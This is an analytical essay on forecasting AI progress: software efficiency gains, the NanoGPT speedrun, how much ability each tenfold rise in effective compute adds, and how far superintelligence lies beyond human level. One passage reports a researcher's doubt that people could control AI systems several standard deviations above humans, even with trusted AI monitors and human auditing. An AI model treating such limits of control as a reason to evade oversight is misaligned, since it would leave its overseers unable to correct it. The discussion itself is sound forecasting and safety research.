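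The 22,000-fold estimate comes from tests of how well models predict Wikipedia and similar text. A training set full of exam questions would help little on those tests, so scale dependence is the better explanation. The faster estimates from 2025 and 2026 use benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Developers have spent years collecting data for those subjects, so better data may explain more of the gains.

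### Byrnes's breakdown

Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, divides progress into five kinds. He thinks improvements to the core learning method, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have produced a gain of less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year. He considers methods that let models handle longer texts important but can't quantify their effect. Engineering optimisations make better use of particular chips, and their gains are limited because a chip can't be more than 100% busy. Better data is the fourth kind. The fifth covers changes such as reasoning and training on human feedback, which he thinks efficiency figures describe poorly.

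Byrnes uses this breakdown to challenge Dario Amodei's guess of 4× a year, which would compound to about 16,000× over seven years. He suspects double counting. If a company buys more chips, its utilisation may fall from 60% to 40% because more chips are harder to coordinate. Engineers who then restore it to 60% might record a 1.5× software gain. But an outside analyst who assumes constant utilisation has already included that 1.5× in the growth of compute.

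As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small open project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's calculation that training a model to GPT-2's level cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in January 2026, a drop of about 600×. Byrnes suggests the drop could come from cheaper hardware (6×), the learning method (5×), engineering (2.5×) and data (8×). He chose these numbers to multiply to 600, so they show only that his account is possible. He also says he has no experience training language models, and his estimate for the learning method relies heavily on Gundlach and colleagues.

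### The NanoGPT speedrun

A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun provides evidence about progress at a fixed small scale. Entrants use eight H100 chips to train a language model as fast as they can to a set loss, roughly that of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Everyone uses the same dataset, so better data can't explain the improvement in training time.

METR (2026) classified the ideas behind the 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026, which together cut the training time 31-fold, from 45 minutes to 1.43. Ideas that entrants took directly from papers and software libraries contributed a 6.7× speedup, adaptations of existing work 3.0×, and new inventions 1.6×. Developers later used one of the inventions, the Muon optimizer, to train large models such as Kimi K2.

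A 31-fold gain in 22 months is about 6.5× a year, but much of it came from entrants catching up with published research. Gundlach therefore spreads the gain over the whole period since GPT-2 and gets 1.6× a year. His team's experiments imply almost exactly the same rate for runs of 10^18 FLOP, though he calls the match suspiciously close. For 2019 to 2023, which both sources cover, the experiments imply a total gain of 2.9× and the speedrun 6.8×. The speedrun's gains were about as large for a model with 1.5 billion parameters as for the standard one, so none of its innovations seems to depend on scale as strongly as the transformer does.

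Progress in the contest has sped up since then. By October 2026 the record stood at 39.9 seconds, and *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) cut it to 6.7 seconds by giving the model hints retrieved from stored n-grams, which are short sequences of tokens. The total speed-up since May 2024 is now about 400×, or 2.6 OOMs. Over the seven years that Gundlach uses, that is roughly 2.4× a year, well above his earlier figure.

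So new ideas can still produce large gains without more compute or better data, at least in a small model. Brunborg's method might not help a frontier model, because a much larger network can memorise many common sequences on its own. Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, has said that some of its earlier innovations are unlikely to work at larger scales.

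## How much more capable does a tenfold increase make a system?

Effective compute measures what goes into a system, so a forecaster also needs to estimate how much ability a given increase in it adds. The published estimates are based on human exams, games and benchmarks. Very little of this evidence concerns systems better than the best people, the range that matters most for forecasting superhuman AI.

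### More copies, faster thinking or better thinking

Suppose better software cuts the compute needed to train a model of a given capability tenfold. A developer could use this gain in three ways. It could train an equally capable but smaller model and run more copies of it. If model size and training data grow in equal proportion, the model would be about 3.2 times smaller (the square root of ten), so the same chips could run about 3.2 times as many copies. The developer could also use the gain to make each copy run faster. Or it could use the original amount of training compute to train a more capable model.

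In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt proposes a mix of all three. He speculates that each OOM gives 3 times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed, and a gain in quality that he describes both as a 20-fold rise in rank among human professionals and as about 1.2 standard deviations (SDs) of human ability. Together, the extra copies and speed multiply the amount of thinking by 3.75. Greenblatt doesn't claim this is the best mix. He includes extra copies partly because some work benefits from parallel effort, and partly because a developer in a hurry would train smaller models to fit more generations into a year.

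Greenblatt's mix may be too generous. Much of the evidence for the gain in quality compares models that differ by a whole OOM or more, with nothing set aside for extra copies. A 3.75-fold increase in the amount of thinking takes 0.57 OOMs of running compute. By the earlier estimate, saving one OOM of running compute takes one to two OOMs of training compute, so this increase would use about 0.6 to 1.1 OOMs, which is most or all of the tenfold increase. The mix is still possible if software also reduces the compute needed to run models in ways that effective compute doesn't count, or if an OOM used entirely for quality adds much more than 1.2 SDs.

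### Rank and standard deviations

On the rank model, moving from 1,000th best software engineer to 100th is a tenfold improvement, and so is moving from 100th to 10th. Greenblatt suggests a tenfold improvement takes about the same effective compute anywhere in the top quarter of a profession. He extends the scale past the best person alive by imagining many copies of Earth, each with its own population. A system ten times better in rank than the world's best engineer would match the best engineer across ten Earths.

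The other model assumes that ability in a profession follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. Someone one SD above the median is then ahead of 84% of the field, and someone two SDs above is ahead of 98%. The table shows Greenblatt's example of a profession with 2 million members.

| SDs above the median | Position in the field | Rise in rank from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000th | |
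| 1 | 320,000th | 3× |
| 2 | 46,000th | 7× |
| 3 | 2,700th | 17× |
| 4 | 63rd | 43× |
| 5 | best of 2 Earths | 110× |
| 6 | best of 500 Earths | 290× |
| 7 | best of 400,000 Earths | 770× |

Each further SD is worth a larger rise in rank than the one before, so the two models diverge in the tail. If E is the number of OOMs gained, the share of people who are still better than the system falls roughly as follows:

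rank model: share ∝ 10^(−1.3 × E)

SD model: share ∝ e^(−z²/2), where z = starting SDs + 1.2 × E

The 1.3 is the base-10 logarithm of 20. At about 1.5 SDs above the median, the models make the same prediction, because a step of 1.2 SDs there is also a 20-fold rise in rank. At 5 SDs, the same step is a 1,000-fold rise, and a 20-fold rise is only about 0.55 SDs. The rank model therefore predicts less than half as much progress per OOM above the human range.

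Greenblatt prefers the SD model partly because of the board game Go. He guesses that a Go program built with today's best methods and 10^25 FLOP would be 3 to 8 OOMs of effective compute past the point where programs first beat the best human, and that it would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. The rank model requires about 7 OOMs to reach that level, so it predicts much too slow an improvement if the true distance is 3 OOMs, but not if it is 8. His more persuasive reason is that a program might play so well that no number of Earths would produce its equal, and the rank model can't describe that well.

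The SD model has a similar problem, since he thinks human variation probably ends at 7 to 9 SDs above the median. Past that point, another SD means more of whatever makes some people better than others, at a level no person could reach. He expects the rank model to be more accurate near the top of the human range, because AI systems have crossed that part of the range more slowly than the SD model predicts.

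### Exams and competitions

Greenblatt's estimate of roughly 1 SD per OOM comes mainly from two comparisons between OpenAI models. One compares GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 by converting their percentiles among human test-takers to SDs and taking the difference. GPT-4 was ahead by 0.5 SDs on the SAT (for US college entrance), 1.2 on the LSAT (for law school), 1.0 on the quantitative part of the GRE (for graduate school), 1.4 on its verbal part, and 1.9 on a school calculus exam, for an average lead of 1.2 SDs.

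Greenblatt puts the difference in effective compute between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at 1 to 1.5 OOMs. GPT-3.5 probably used about a tenth of GPT-4's training compute, and its low price suggests that OpenAI had made it smaller than the best size for its training compute. Dividing 1.2 SDs by 1 to 1.5 OOMs gives 0.8 to 1.2 SDs per OOM, but using a single exam could give anything from 0.3 to 1.9.

Scoring well on an exam is also quite different from doing research. These exams have short questions with known answers, and a model trained on much of the internet has probably seen many similar ones. A researcher has to choose a question, judge which experiments are worth running and notice when a result is wrong, and this work often takes months.

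The size of an SD also depends on the population. An SD among everyone who takes the SAT is probably a bigger step than an SD among professional researchers, who have already passed several rounds of selection. Greenblatt admits that he mixes the two but doubts that it changes much. AI Futures Project defines superintelligence as if everyone who took the SAT had trained for the profession in question, so that the bar doesn't depend on how large and how selective each profession is.

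The other comparison covers o1-preview, o1 and o3, which OpenAI trained to reason at length. Each successive model was about 1 SD better on Codeforces, a programming contest, and on AIME, a mathematics competition. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and Greenblatt thinks a similar increase between o1-preview and o1 is plausible. The equal gains fit the SD model better than the rank model.

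However, the OOMs in this comparison measure only the compute used for reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards successful attempts. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of a model's training compute, multiplying it by ten raises the total by only 9%. Nobody has measured how much extra pre-training would have produced the same improvement, so the tenfold increase could be worth much less than one OOM of effective compute, or more than one. Both contests also have answers that a computer can check, which suits reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that the recent speed-up in AI progress is concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that it may not extend to work that is harder to check.

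### Go and brain size

Two other comparisons suggest that an OOM adds considerably more than 1 SD. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, and DeepMind published its rating over the course of training. Between hours 15 and 40, the rating rose from about 2400, roughly the level of the 1,000th-best human, to about 4000, somewhat above the best. By hour 40 the system had used 2.7 times as much compute as at hour 15. Greenblatt estimates the gain at 1.9 SDs, which works out to a little over 4 SDs per OOM.

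Greenblatt lowers this to between 2 and 4 because a rating curve from one run can make progress look too fast. A developer who planned to stop at hour 15 would have chosen a smaller network and different training settings, and might have reached the same level with less compute. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero seems to have needed more compute to reach both ratings, which is some evidence that size matters. AlphaGo Zero also searches through possible moves while it plays, and Greenblatt thinks the return might be close to 1 SD per OOM without that search.

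Compute is also unusually easy to turn into skill in Go, because a program can play millions of games against itself and every game has a clear winner. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* adds that ratings measure ability well in games because being good at a game is nearly the same as winning it. Few other kinds of work have an equivalent of winning.

The brain estimate starts from the finding that people whose brains are 1 SD larger score about 0.3 SDs higher on IQ tests. One SD of brain size is about 12% of volume, so a tenfold increase in volume would take about 20 successive 12% increases (1.12^20 is roughly 10). If training compute is proportional to brain size, that gives 20 × 0.3, or 6 SDs per OOM.

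Greenblatt also considers other ways to match brains to models. Developers who increase training compute tenfold usually make the model only about 3.2 times larger and use the rest for more data, which cuts the estimate to 3 SDs. If the connections between neurons grow with the square of brain size, the estimate is also about 3. His estimate is 5 for a case halfway between proportional and squared growth, although the same arithmetic gives about 4.

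Some of the correlation may not be caused by brain size. Ageing shrinks brains and also lowers test scores for other reasons, and harmful mutations might do both too. On the other hand, a larger brain doesn't get more experience to learn from, whereas a developer can increase data along with model size. The estimate also extrapolates far beyond the normal human range, applying the relationship to a tenfold difference in size when nearly everyone is within 3 SDs of average brain size, a range that spans only a factor of two.

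Greenblatt gives more weight to the record of AI models than to brains, but the brain comparison still raises his estimate somewhat. He warns that 1.2 sounds more precise than it is, and that he means a bit above 1 with huge error bars. That seems a fair reading of weak evidence, since the comparisons closest to today's AI systems give about 1, the higher figures come from a board game and from biology, and none of them measures research.

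### From the median researcher to the best

A forecaster can measure AI progress in units of the gap between a company's median researcher and its best, rather than in exam percentiles. In Greenblatt's example, AI takes two years to cross that gap at the normal pace of progress, so five more years at that pace would put it 2.5 gaps beyond the best researcher. The method works with any measure that rises smoothly through the human range, such as how much progress a researcher makes with a fixed amount of experiment compute.

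He puts the median researcher at an AI company 1.5 SDs above the median of the wider field and the best few 4.5 SDs above it, a gap of 3 SDs. Two years at his rate of 15× a year is 2.35 OOMs, so the example implies about 1.3 SDs per OOM. This is close to his other figure, but it isn't separate evidence, because he assumed the two years for illustration.

The real crossing time will be hard to interpret, since AI will probably be speeding up AI research by then. If the crossing takes one calendar year during which progress is three times as fast as normal, it counts as three normal years, or 3.5 OOMs, and the rate is 0.85 SDs per OOM. Without this correction, the estimate would be 2.6 SDs per OOM. The method is also of limited use until AI is well into the crossing.

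AI Futures Project has quantified the same idea in a model that includes research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. With the model's median settings from December 2025, ten times the effective compute multiplies the value AI gets from each experiment by about 1.8. The best human researchers in the model get 3.7 times as much value per experiment as the median researcher, so one OOM covers about 44% of that gap. If the gap is 3 SDs, as in Greenblatt's example, one OOM is again worth about 1.3 SDs.

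AI Futures Project based the estimate on how quickly AI has moved through the human range on various measures, which is much the same kind of evidence as Greenblatt used. The project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports that Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, has since changed two of his estimates after seeing a forthcoming evaluation of research taste by P-Zero Research. He raised by about 10% his median estimate of how quickly taste improves, and he raised his estimate of the ratio between the best and median researchers from 3.7 to 4. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo uses a rate of improvement about 30% higher than Lifland's new one.

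The earlier *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimated how long human researchers would take to move a system as good as the best of them two further gaps ahead, with no AI help and no extra compute. The median estimate was 19 years, with an 80% interval from 2.3 to 380 years. The interval is so wide partly because it is uncertain how fast research gets harder, and partly because no one knows much about how large the two gaps are.

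### Benchmark points and task length

Benchmark estimates measure the effect of compute more directly, though they don't compare systems with people. Ho and colleagues found that capability rises by 0.168 units on their scale for each natural-log unit of compute, so a tenfold increase adds 0.168 × 2.303, or 0.39 units. For their three LLaMA families, the figure ranges from 0.28 to 0.46. GPT-5 is 1.05 units above GPT-4, so a tenfold increase in compute adds a little over a third of that difference.

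We can convert this to points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, the two models that fix the index's scale. They are 20 points apart on the ECI and 0.68 or 0.84 units apart on Ho and colleagues' scale, depending on the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so one OOM corresponds to about 9 to 11 ECI points. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* supports a similar figure. It puts current ECI growth at 15 points a year, which is 9 to 13 points per OOM if effective compute grows 15× to 50× a year.

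The update also finds that the leading AI company's revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 ECI points. At 10 points per OOM, each OOM has corresponded to a 4.6-fold increase in revenue. Revenue at least has meaningful units, but it also grows as customers discover what existing models can do and as companies devote more of their chips to serving them.

The time horizon is easier to picture. The 2.8-fold gain that Whitfill and colleagues found for ten times the compute is 1.5 doublings. Ho and colleagues give a formula for converting their capability units into time horizons:

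time horizon = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

An extra 0.39 units multiplies the horizon by e^(3.69 × 0.39), or about 4.2. The formula explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. But it comes from comparing models from different dates and developers, so it may not hold exactly when only compute changes.

A forum post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, plotted METR's time horizons against Epoch AI's compute estimates. Time horizons grew 5-fold per OOM of training compute, or 3.2-fold for four GPT models alone. Newer models in the plot have better software as well as more compute, and the method attributes the gains from both to compute, as the post notes. These figures therefore probably overstate the gain from an OOM of effective compute.

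| Estimate | Gain per OOM | What it holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, converted to ECI | 9 to 11 points | Software, within three LLaMA families |
| Ho and colleagues, converted to time horizon | 4.2× (2.8× to 5.5×) | Software, within three LLaMA families |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 2.8× time horizon | Software, within two families |
| *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* | 5× (GPT models: 3.2×) time horizon | Nothing |

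So one OOM turns a one-hour horizon into roughly three or four hours, at least for software tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning, but were growing at similar rates. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system was growing much more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year. The gain per OOM may therefore carry over to some other kinds of work, even where ability is far lower, but clearly not to all of them.

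### Do the returns shrink?

If each OOM adds less capability than the one before, all these rates overstate the gains for systems beyond today's. Gains flatten at the top of the two model families that Whitfill and colleagues studied, which hints at such diminishing returns. Part of the flattening arises because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the extra compute made the model larger without giving it more data. When the researchers corrected for this, a straight line explained 95% of the variation instead of 91%. A curve with diminishing returns explained 97%.

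They consider this weak evidence, but whether returns are constant or falling matters a lot for forecasts. A slowdown in OpenAI's compute growth delayed the projected arrival of one-week time horizons by two years with constant returns and by seven years with falling returns.

AI Futures Project expects the returns to rise instead when it measures ability by time horizon. If a system eventually outperforms people at tasks of every length, its time horizon is infinite, so the time horizon must at some point start doubling faster. But METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing the setting for this effect can move the project's forecast for fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. It suggests that the time horizon is probably too poorly defined to determine the right setting.

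The recent record doesn't settle the question either. Time horizons have grown faster since 2024, as we would expect if returns were rising, but Kokotajlo thinks the more likely cause is the rapid scaling of reinforcement learning, which can't continue at its early pace.

The disagreement is partly about which scale to use. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, so steady gains in ability would appear as steady doublings of the time horizon. A constant 2.8-fold gain per OOM would then be a constant return. The essay points out that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If ability were proportional to time horizon, that single update would be a bigger advance than all progress in AI up to Opus 4.5, which is hard to believe.

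Greenblatt's SDs have the same weakness as ECI points, because the assumed bell curve determines how far apart two ranks are.

Forecasting AI research requires an estimate of how much more a better researcher gets done. Greenblatt observes that the best research scientists at AI companies are much more productive than the median ones, which suggests that greater ability would keep helping at least slightly beyond the human range. But he thinks the returns could fall sharply soon after that, and that human data might not reveal this in advance. In AI Futures Project's December 2025 settings, moving from the median researcher to the best makes each experiment 3.7 times as valuable. If two more steps of that size had the same effect, a system would get about 50 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher does, though there is no evidence yet on whether experiments that good exist.

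## How many orders of magnitude lie between human-level and vastly superhuman systems?

If each extra OOM of effective compute adds about one standard deviation (SD) of human ability, the number of OOMs between human-level and vastly superhuman systems is roughly the number of SDs between them. Forecasters define these two terms in several ways, and the choice of definition, together with uncertainty about how much ability an OOM adds, can move the answer from about one OOM to ten.

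### Where to start and stop counting

Most forecasts start the count when AI takes over AI research, because from then on better software can help produce still better software. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research considers research fully automated if a company could take all but five or ten people off it and, after a short adjustment, its research would slow by less than 5%. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, sets the threshold at AI that can replace each of a company's researchers with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Together, the 30 systems would do 900 times as much thinking as the researcher they replace, at about the same quality.

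AI Futures Project puts more weight on quality. Using 1% of a present-day company's compute, its "superhuman AI researcher" must choose and interpret experiments as well as that company would if all its researchers matched the best one. It must also be able to do all the coding with 5% of the compute. The project's earlier definition also required the systems to be 30 times as numerous as the best researchers and 30 times as fast. Forethought considers that earlier definition more demanding than its own because it expects one top researcher to be worth much more than 30 average ones.

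Being the best at AI research doesn't make a system the best at law or accounting, so AI Futures Project uses a broader test for AI that at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. To pass, a system with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare must be able to automate 95% of the remote-work jobs in the United States. It has to do only a tenth of these jobs at once, using half of the country's AI compute, but it must be able to do whichever tenth is chosen.

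Two further capability levels are above the best humans. A "superintelligent AI researcher" is ahead of a company's best human researcher by twice the gap between that person and the company's median researcher. "Artificial superintelligence" is ahead of the best humans at virtually all cognitive work by twice the gap between them and the median professional. AI Futures Project measures these gaps much as Greenblatt does, by finding the share of people across imagined parallel Earths who would outperform the AI and converting that share into standard deviations.

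In a profession of 2 million people, the best person is about 5 SDs above the median. An artificial superintelligence would have to be 10 SDs above that person, or 15 above the median. If the bell curve continued that far, only one professional in about 3×10^50 would be as good, and finding one would take roughly 10^44 Earths. Human variation almost certainly ends long before that, so the 15 SD figure extends the scale beyond any possible person.

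A system meets a lower bar for "vastly superhuman" if it is as far above the best humans as they are above ordinary professionals. In the same profession, that means 5 standard deviations above the best person instead of 10.

An AI system is unlikely to pass any of these bars in every skill at once. Greenblatt points out that AI could be radically superhuman at some parts of a job by the time it competes with top experts at the whole job. An AI therefore passes a bar that covers virtually all tasks only once its weakest skills are good enough, and by then its strongest skills may be far past human level.

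### Six orders of magnitude, worked through

Greenblatt's median forecast for the first year after full automation is an increase of six OOMs, and he has worked out what that might do. He starts with 20,000 AI researchers running in parallel at 50 times human speed, each about as good as the tenth-best human in the field. After some time to adapt, each would be about as good as the 100th-best human in similar professions. Multiplying the number of copies by their speed gives the equivalent of a million human researchers.

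Greenblatt gets the figure of 50 by multiplying four guesses: a factor of 3 for working all hours without getting tired, 5 for faster thinking, 2 for better coordination, and 2 for varying how long the systems think or passing work to a faster and cheaper model. The result is 60, which he rounds down to 50 in case he has been too generous. Only the factor of 5 is speed in the ordinary sense, so "50 times human speed" partly measures output.

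Each OOM then adds his usual mix of 3 times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed and 1.2 SDs of quality. Over six OOMs:

copies: 20,000 × 3^6 ≈ 15 million

speed: 50 × 1.25^6 ≈ 190 times human speed

quality: 6 × 1.2 = 7.2 SDs

Greenblatt rounds the first two to 20 million copies at 200 times human speed, equivalent to 4 billion workers (2.8 billion without the rounding). He puts the starting systems 0.5 SDs below the best humans at AI research and 1 SD below them in other research fields, so they end up a little over 6 SDs above the best humans.

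Six OOMs lead to a much less impressive system on his alternative model, in which each OOM brings a 20-fold rise in rank. The system rises from 100th place to the level of the best person from a million Earths. On the bell curve, that is just over 2 SDs above the best human on one Earth.

Whether a lead of 6 SDs is vast depends mainly on whom we count as ordinary. Greenblatt puts a company's best researchers 3 SDs above its median one. The lead is twice that gap, which is enough to meet AI Futures Project's definition of a superintelligent AI researcher. But the best person in a whole profession is 5 SDs above the median, and 6 SDs is only 1.2 times that gap, well short of artificial superintelligence. Forethought, which borrows Greenblatt's example, describes the lead as about three times the gap between a top expert and a median expert.

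Much of the advantage wouldn't show up in standard deviations, because the systems would also do thousands of times as much thinking as before. Greenblatt expects that together they would easily outcompete the whole world at anything limited mainly by thinking. He gives them about a 50% chance of producing, within a year, technological change as great as that from extreme forms of atomically precise manufacturing (building things atom by atom).

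He also doubts that people could control them using trusted AIs no better than those available when he wrote. He thinks control might be barely possible, with a lot of human auditing, if the systems were only 4 SDs above humans and their speed and numbers were tightly limited. At 1.2 SDs per OOM, going from 4 to 6 SDs takes 1.7 OOMs, or about a year of recent progress if the faster estimates of software growth are right.

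### How many OOMs a given lead requires

The same calculation also runs backwards. A forecaster can fix the lead and solve for the OOMs:

OOMs needed = (lead over the best humans + initial shortfall) / SDs per OOM

The table assumes a system that starts out as capable as the best humans. Rates of 1 and 1.2 SDs per OOM fit comparisons between AI models, while a rate of 3 is closer to the figures from brain size and Go.

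| Lead over the best humans | Size in SDs | OOMs at 1 SD each | OOMs at 1.2 SDs each | OOMs at 3 SDs each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between a company's median and best researchers | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Gap between a profession's median and best members | 5 | 5 | 4.2 | 1.7 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 6 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 10 | 10 | 8.3 | 3.3 |

A system that starts 1 SD below the best humans needs another 1, 0.8 or 0.3 OOMs, depending on the number of SDs gained per OOM. At 1.2 SDs per OOM, then, the lower bar for a vastly superhuman system is a little over four OOMs away, and artificial superintelligence is a little over eight. If effective compute kept growing 15× to 50× a year, with no speed-up from AI, reaching them would take about 2.5 to 3.5 years and 5 to 7 years, respectively.

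In AI Futures Project's December 2025 settings, an OOM covers about 44% of the gap between the median researcher and the best, rather than a fixed number of SDs. A superintelligent AI researcher is two such gaps ahead of the best human, which is about 4.5 OOMs. This is close to the table's figure of 5, but both figures depend on how quickly AI has moved through the human range.

Nobody knows whether that pace would continue above the human range. Under the rank model, getting 5 SDs beyond the best human would take about 13 OOMs, and getting 10 SDs beyond would take about 34. Greenblatt thinks the model predicts progress that is too slow at these levels. Still, choosing between two curves that fit the human range about equally well changes the answer more than anything in the table does.

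### The effective FLOP gap

One often-quoted figure, four OOMs, covers the approach to human level rather than the distance beyond it. It comes from Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, which calls it the "effective FLOP gap". Davidson compared an AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, with one that could perform all of them as well as a human professional. The gap is how many times more effective compute the second AI takes to train. "Readily" means that businesses could profitably adapt their work to use the AI within a year. Davidson admits that 20% is fairly arbitrary, but a few special cases, such as driving, might account for 5%, and at 50% AI might already be transforming the economy.

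Davidson couldn't directly measure the gap between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do all of them, so he combined several weak clues. He thought that training AI to do every task would take about 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and that 10^27 FLOP, about 300 times the largest run at the time, wouldn't be enough for 20% of tasks, so the gap had to be less than 9 orders of magnitude (OOMs). GPT-3's training run was about 300 times larger than GPT-2's, and he guessed that crossing the gap would take two more improvements of that size, or about 5 OOMs. Projections also suggested that language models would solve some benchmarks about 4 OOMs before others, and he expected real jobs to vary more than benchmarks do.

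Brain size suggested a smaller gap, of about 2 OOMs. People with brains 10% larger score about 5 IQ points higher, which extrapolates to roughly 120 points for a brain ten times as large. Davidson thought 120 points would be enough to cross the gap, which would take 2 OOMs if a model ten times as large needs a hundred times as much training compute. But this estimate doesn't account for the differences between AI and people. An AI that has a huge memory and never gets tired might automate many tasks long before it could do the rest.

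Davidson also noted that automating part of a job is often awkward for businesses, so an AI good enough to take over 20% of tasks in practice might be nearly good enough to take over all of them. On the other hand, the hardest tasks might require month-long training attempts, while ten-second attempts are enough for the easier ones. A month is about 260,000 times as long as ten seconds, which would make the gap more than 5 OOMs. He settled on 4 OOMs, with anything from 1 to 8 plausible. When he ran his model 10,000 times with randomly drawn inputs, the median gap fell to 3.3 OOMs, because he discarded combinations that implied AI could already automate a noticeable share of the economy.

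Astral Codex Ten fairly calls these "hand-wavy considerations". It also describes an objection from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers have long expected AI to improve suddenly. The objection is that someone might invent a kind of AI that works much better than deep learning, which would make estimates of the compute needed irrelevant. The usual example is the step from apes to humans, a modest change in biology that led to nuclear weapons and trips to the moon. Davidson estimated about a 6% chance of a large jump around human level, worth more than ten years of earlier progress.

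Davidson's model calculates the compute needed for every level of automation from only two numbers, the requirement for 100% of tasks and the size of the gap. Suppose new evidence shows that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more compute than Davidson thought, while the requirement for 20% stays the same. The model then lowers the requirement for 5% by a factor of about twelve, though there is no obvious reason why easy tasks should need less compute because hard ones need more.

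Later updates have mostly changed estimates of how fast AI will cross the gap, because compute and software have both grown faster than Davidson assumed, as AI Futures Project notes. If effective compute grows 15× to 50× a year, an increase of four orders of magnitude takes only 2.4 to 3.4 years, even without help from AI.

Davidson defined superintelligence as AI that "very significantly surpasses humans" at nearly all cognitive tasks. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, he estimated how long it would take to get there from human-level AI, but not how many OOMs it would take. He expected the step to take less than a year unless people deliberately slowed down. AI software was already doubling in efficiency about once a year, and human-level AI would multiply the labour behind it more than tenfold, so he thought the next doubling would take a month or less. He listed several things that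 might prevent this, including expensive experiments and training runs that last for months.

AI Futures Project adds that Davidson never claimed his model described the period after full automation well. So his four OOMs and the table's 4.2 are close only by coincidence.

A model can make up for a smaller training run by thinking for longer. Davidson estimated in his report that this could reduce the training compute needed for full automation by one to three OOMs. A system that reached human level with a smaller training run would be further from any superhuman threshold by the same amount.

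### Is there enough room above human level?

All of this assumes that developers can keep adding OOMs. If the stock of chips stays fixed, every OOM has to come from software, and software can't improve forever, since no program will ever make a pocket calculator think like a top scientist. Davidson and Houlden estimate for Forethought that software will be 6 to 16 OOMs from its limits when AI first automates AI research. Their estimate is about how capable a system developers could eventually train with the same amount of compute, not how little compute they would need to train a human-level one.

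Davidson and Houlden use the human brain as a halfway mark. Estimates put a human lifetime of learning at about 10^24 FLOP, which is what a brain performing 10^15 operations a second would use in 30 years. They assume that the first AI to automate AI research will take 10^28 FLOP to train, about 20 times as much as Grok 4, and that, once trained, it will do as much with each operation as a human expert. On these figures, human learning is 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more efficient than the AI's training. Because both figures are very uncertain, Davidson and Houlden widen the estimate to 2 to 6 OOMs.

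This is the better-supported half of the estimate, since brains show that such efficient learning is possible. However, a child doesn't start from nothing, because evolution shaped how brains learn over hundreds of millions of years. Developers would have to find something equally good. The possible gain also depends on how inefficient the first human-level systems are. Matching the brain's efficiency would gain only 2 OOMs if training them takes 10^26 FLOP, but 6 if it takes 10^30.

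To estimate how far software could go beyond the brain, Davidson and Houlden list seven ways to improve on human learning.

| Improvement on human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| More data than a person can take in during a lifetime | 10× to 100,000× |
| A larger share of data that is relevant to the job | 3× to 10× |
| Better data, such as excellent teaching or superhuman examples | 3× to 300× |
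| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3× to 100× |
| Combining the best of human genetic variation | 3× to 10× |
| Better learning algorithms than evolution found | 3× to 30× |
| Better coordination between copies | 3× to 10× |

Multiplying the low figures gives about 7,000, or 4 OOMs, and multiplying the high ones gives about 10^14, or 14 OOMs. Davidson and Houlden find 14 OOMs extremely high and suspect that they have counted some gains more than once. For example, removing irrelevant material from a course makes the data both more relevant and better, so the same gain could be counted twice. They therefore lower the top of the range to 10 OOMs, a figure they chose by judgement. Adding the 2 to 6 OOMs needed to match the brain gives the total of 6 to 16.

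The largest item is the brain's lack of data. A brain has about 10^14 synapses, which roughly correspond to a model's parameters. If each second of experience counts as one data point, a person takes in only about 10^9 in 30 years. The Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and data calls for about 20 data points per parameter, which is two million times as many as a person gets. By that rule, a smaller model trained on far more data could equal the brain with 4.5 orders of magnitude less compute.

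But the rule comes from experiments on language models, and the best balance for a brain may be completely different, as Davidson and Houlden acknowledge. Counting one data point per second is also arbitrary. If a second of sight and sound counts as a thousand data points, the shortfall drops from two million to two thousand.

Some of the other items have clearer mechanisms. Signals cross the brain slowly, and each synapse changes only in response to activity nearby, whereas AI training can adjust a whole network at once. Evolution is also a blind search that can get stuck with poor designs, such as the giraffe's nerve that runs down the neck and back up to end close to where it started. But chips have their own constraints, such as limited access to memory. The brain's hardware and software also evolved together, which can't happen if the chips are fixed.

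Forethought also considers the objection that gains this large have no precedent. The biggest example it cites is a 100-fold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training a model to GPT-2's level. The 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023 is 4.3 OOMs, which is still below the range. Part of that gain probably depended on larger training runs, which would stop growing if the stock of chips were fixed.

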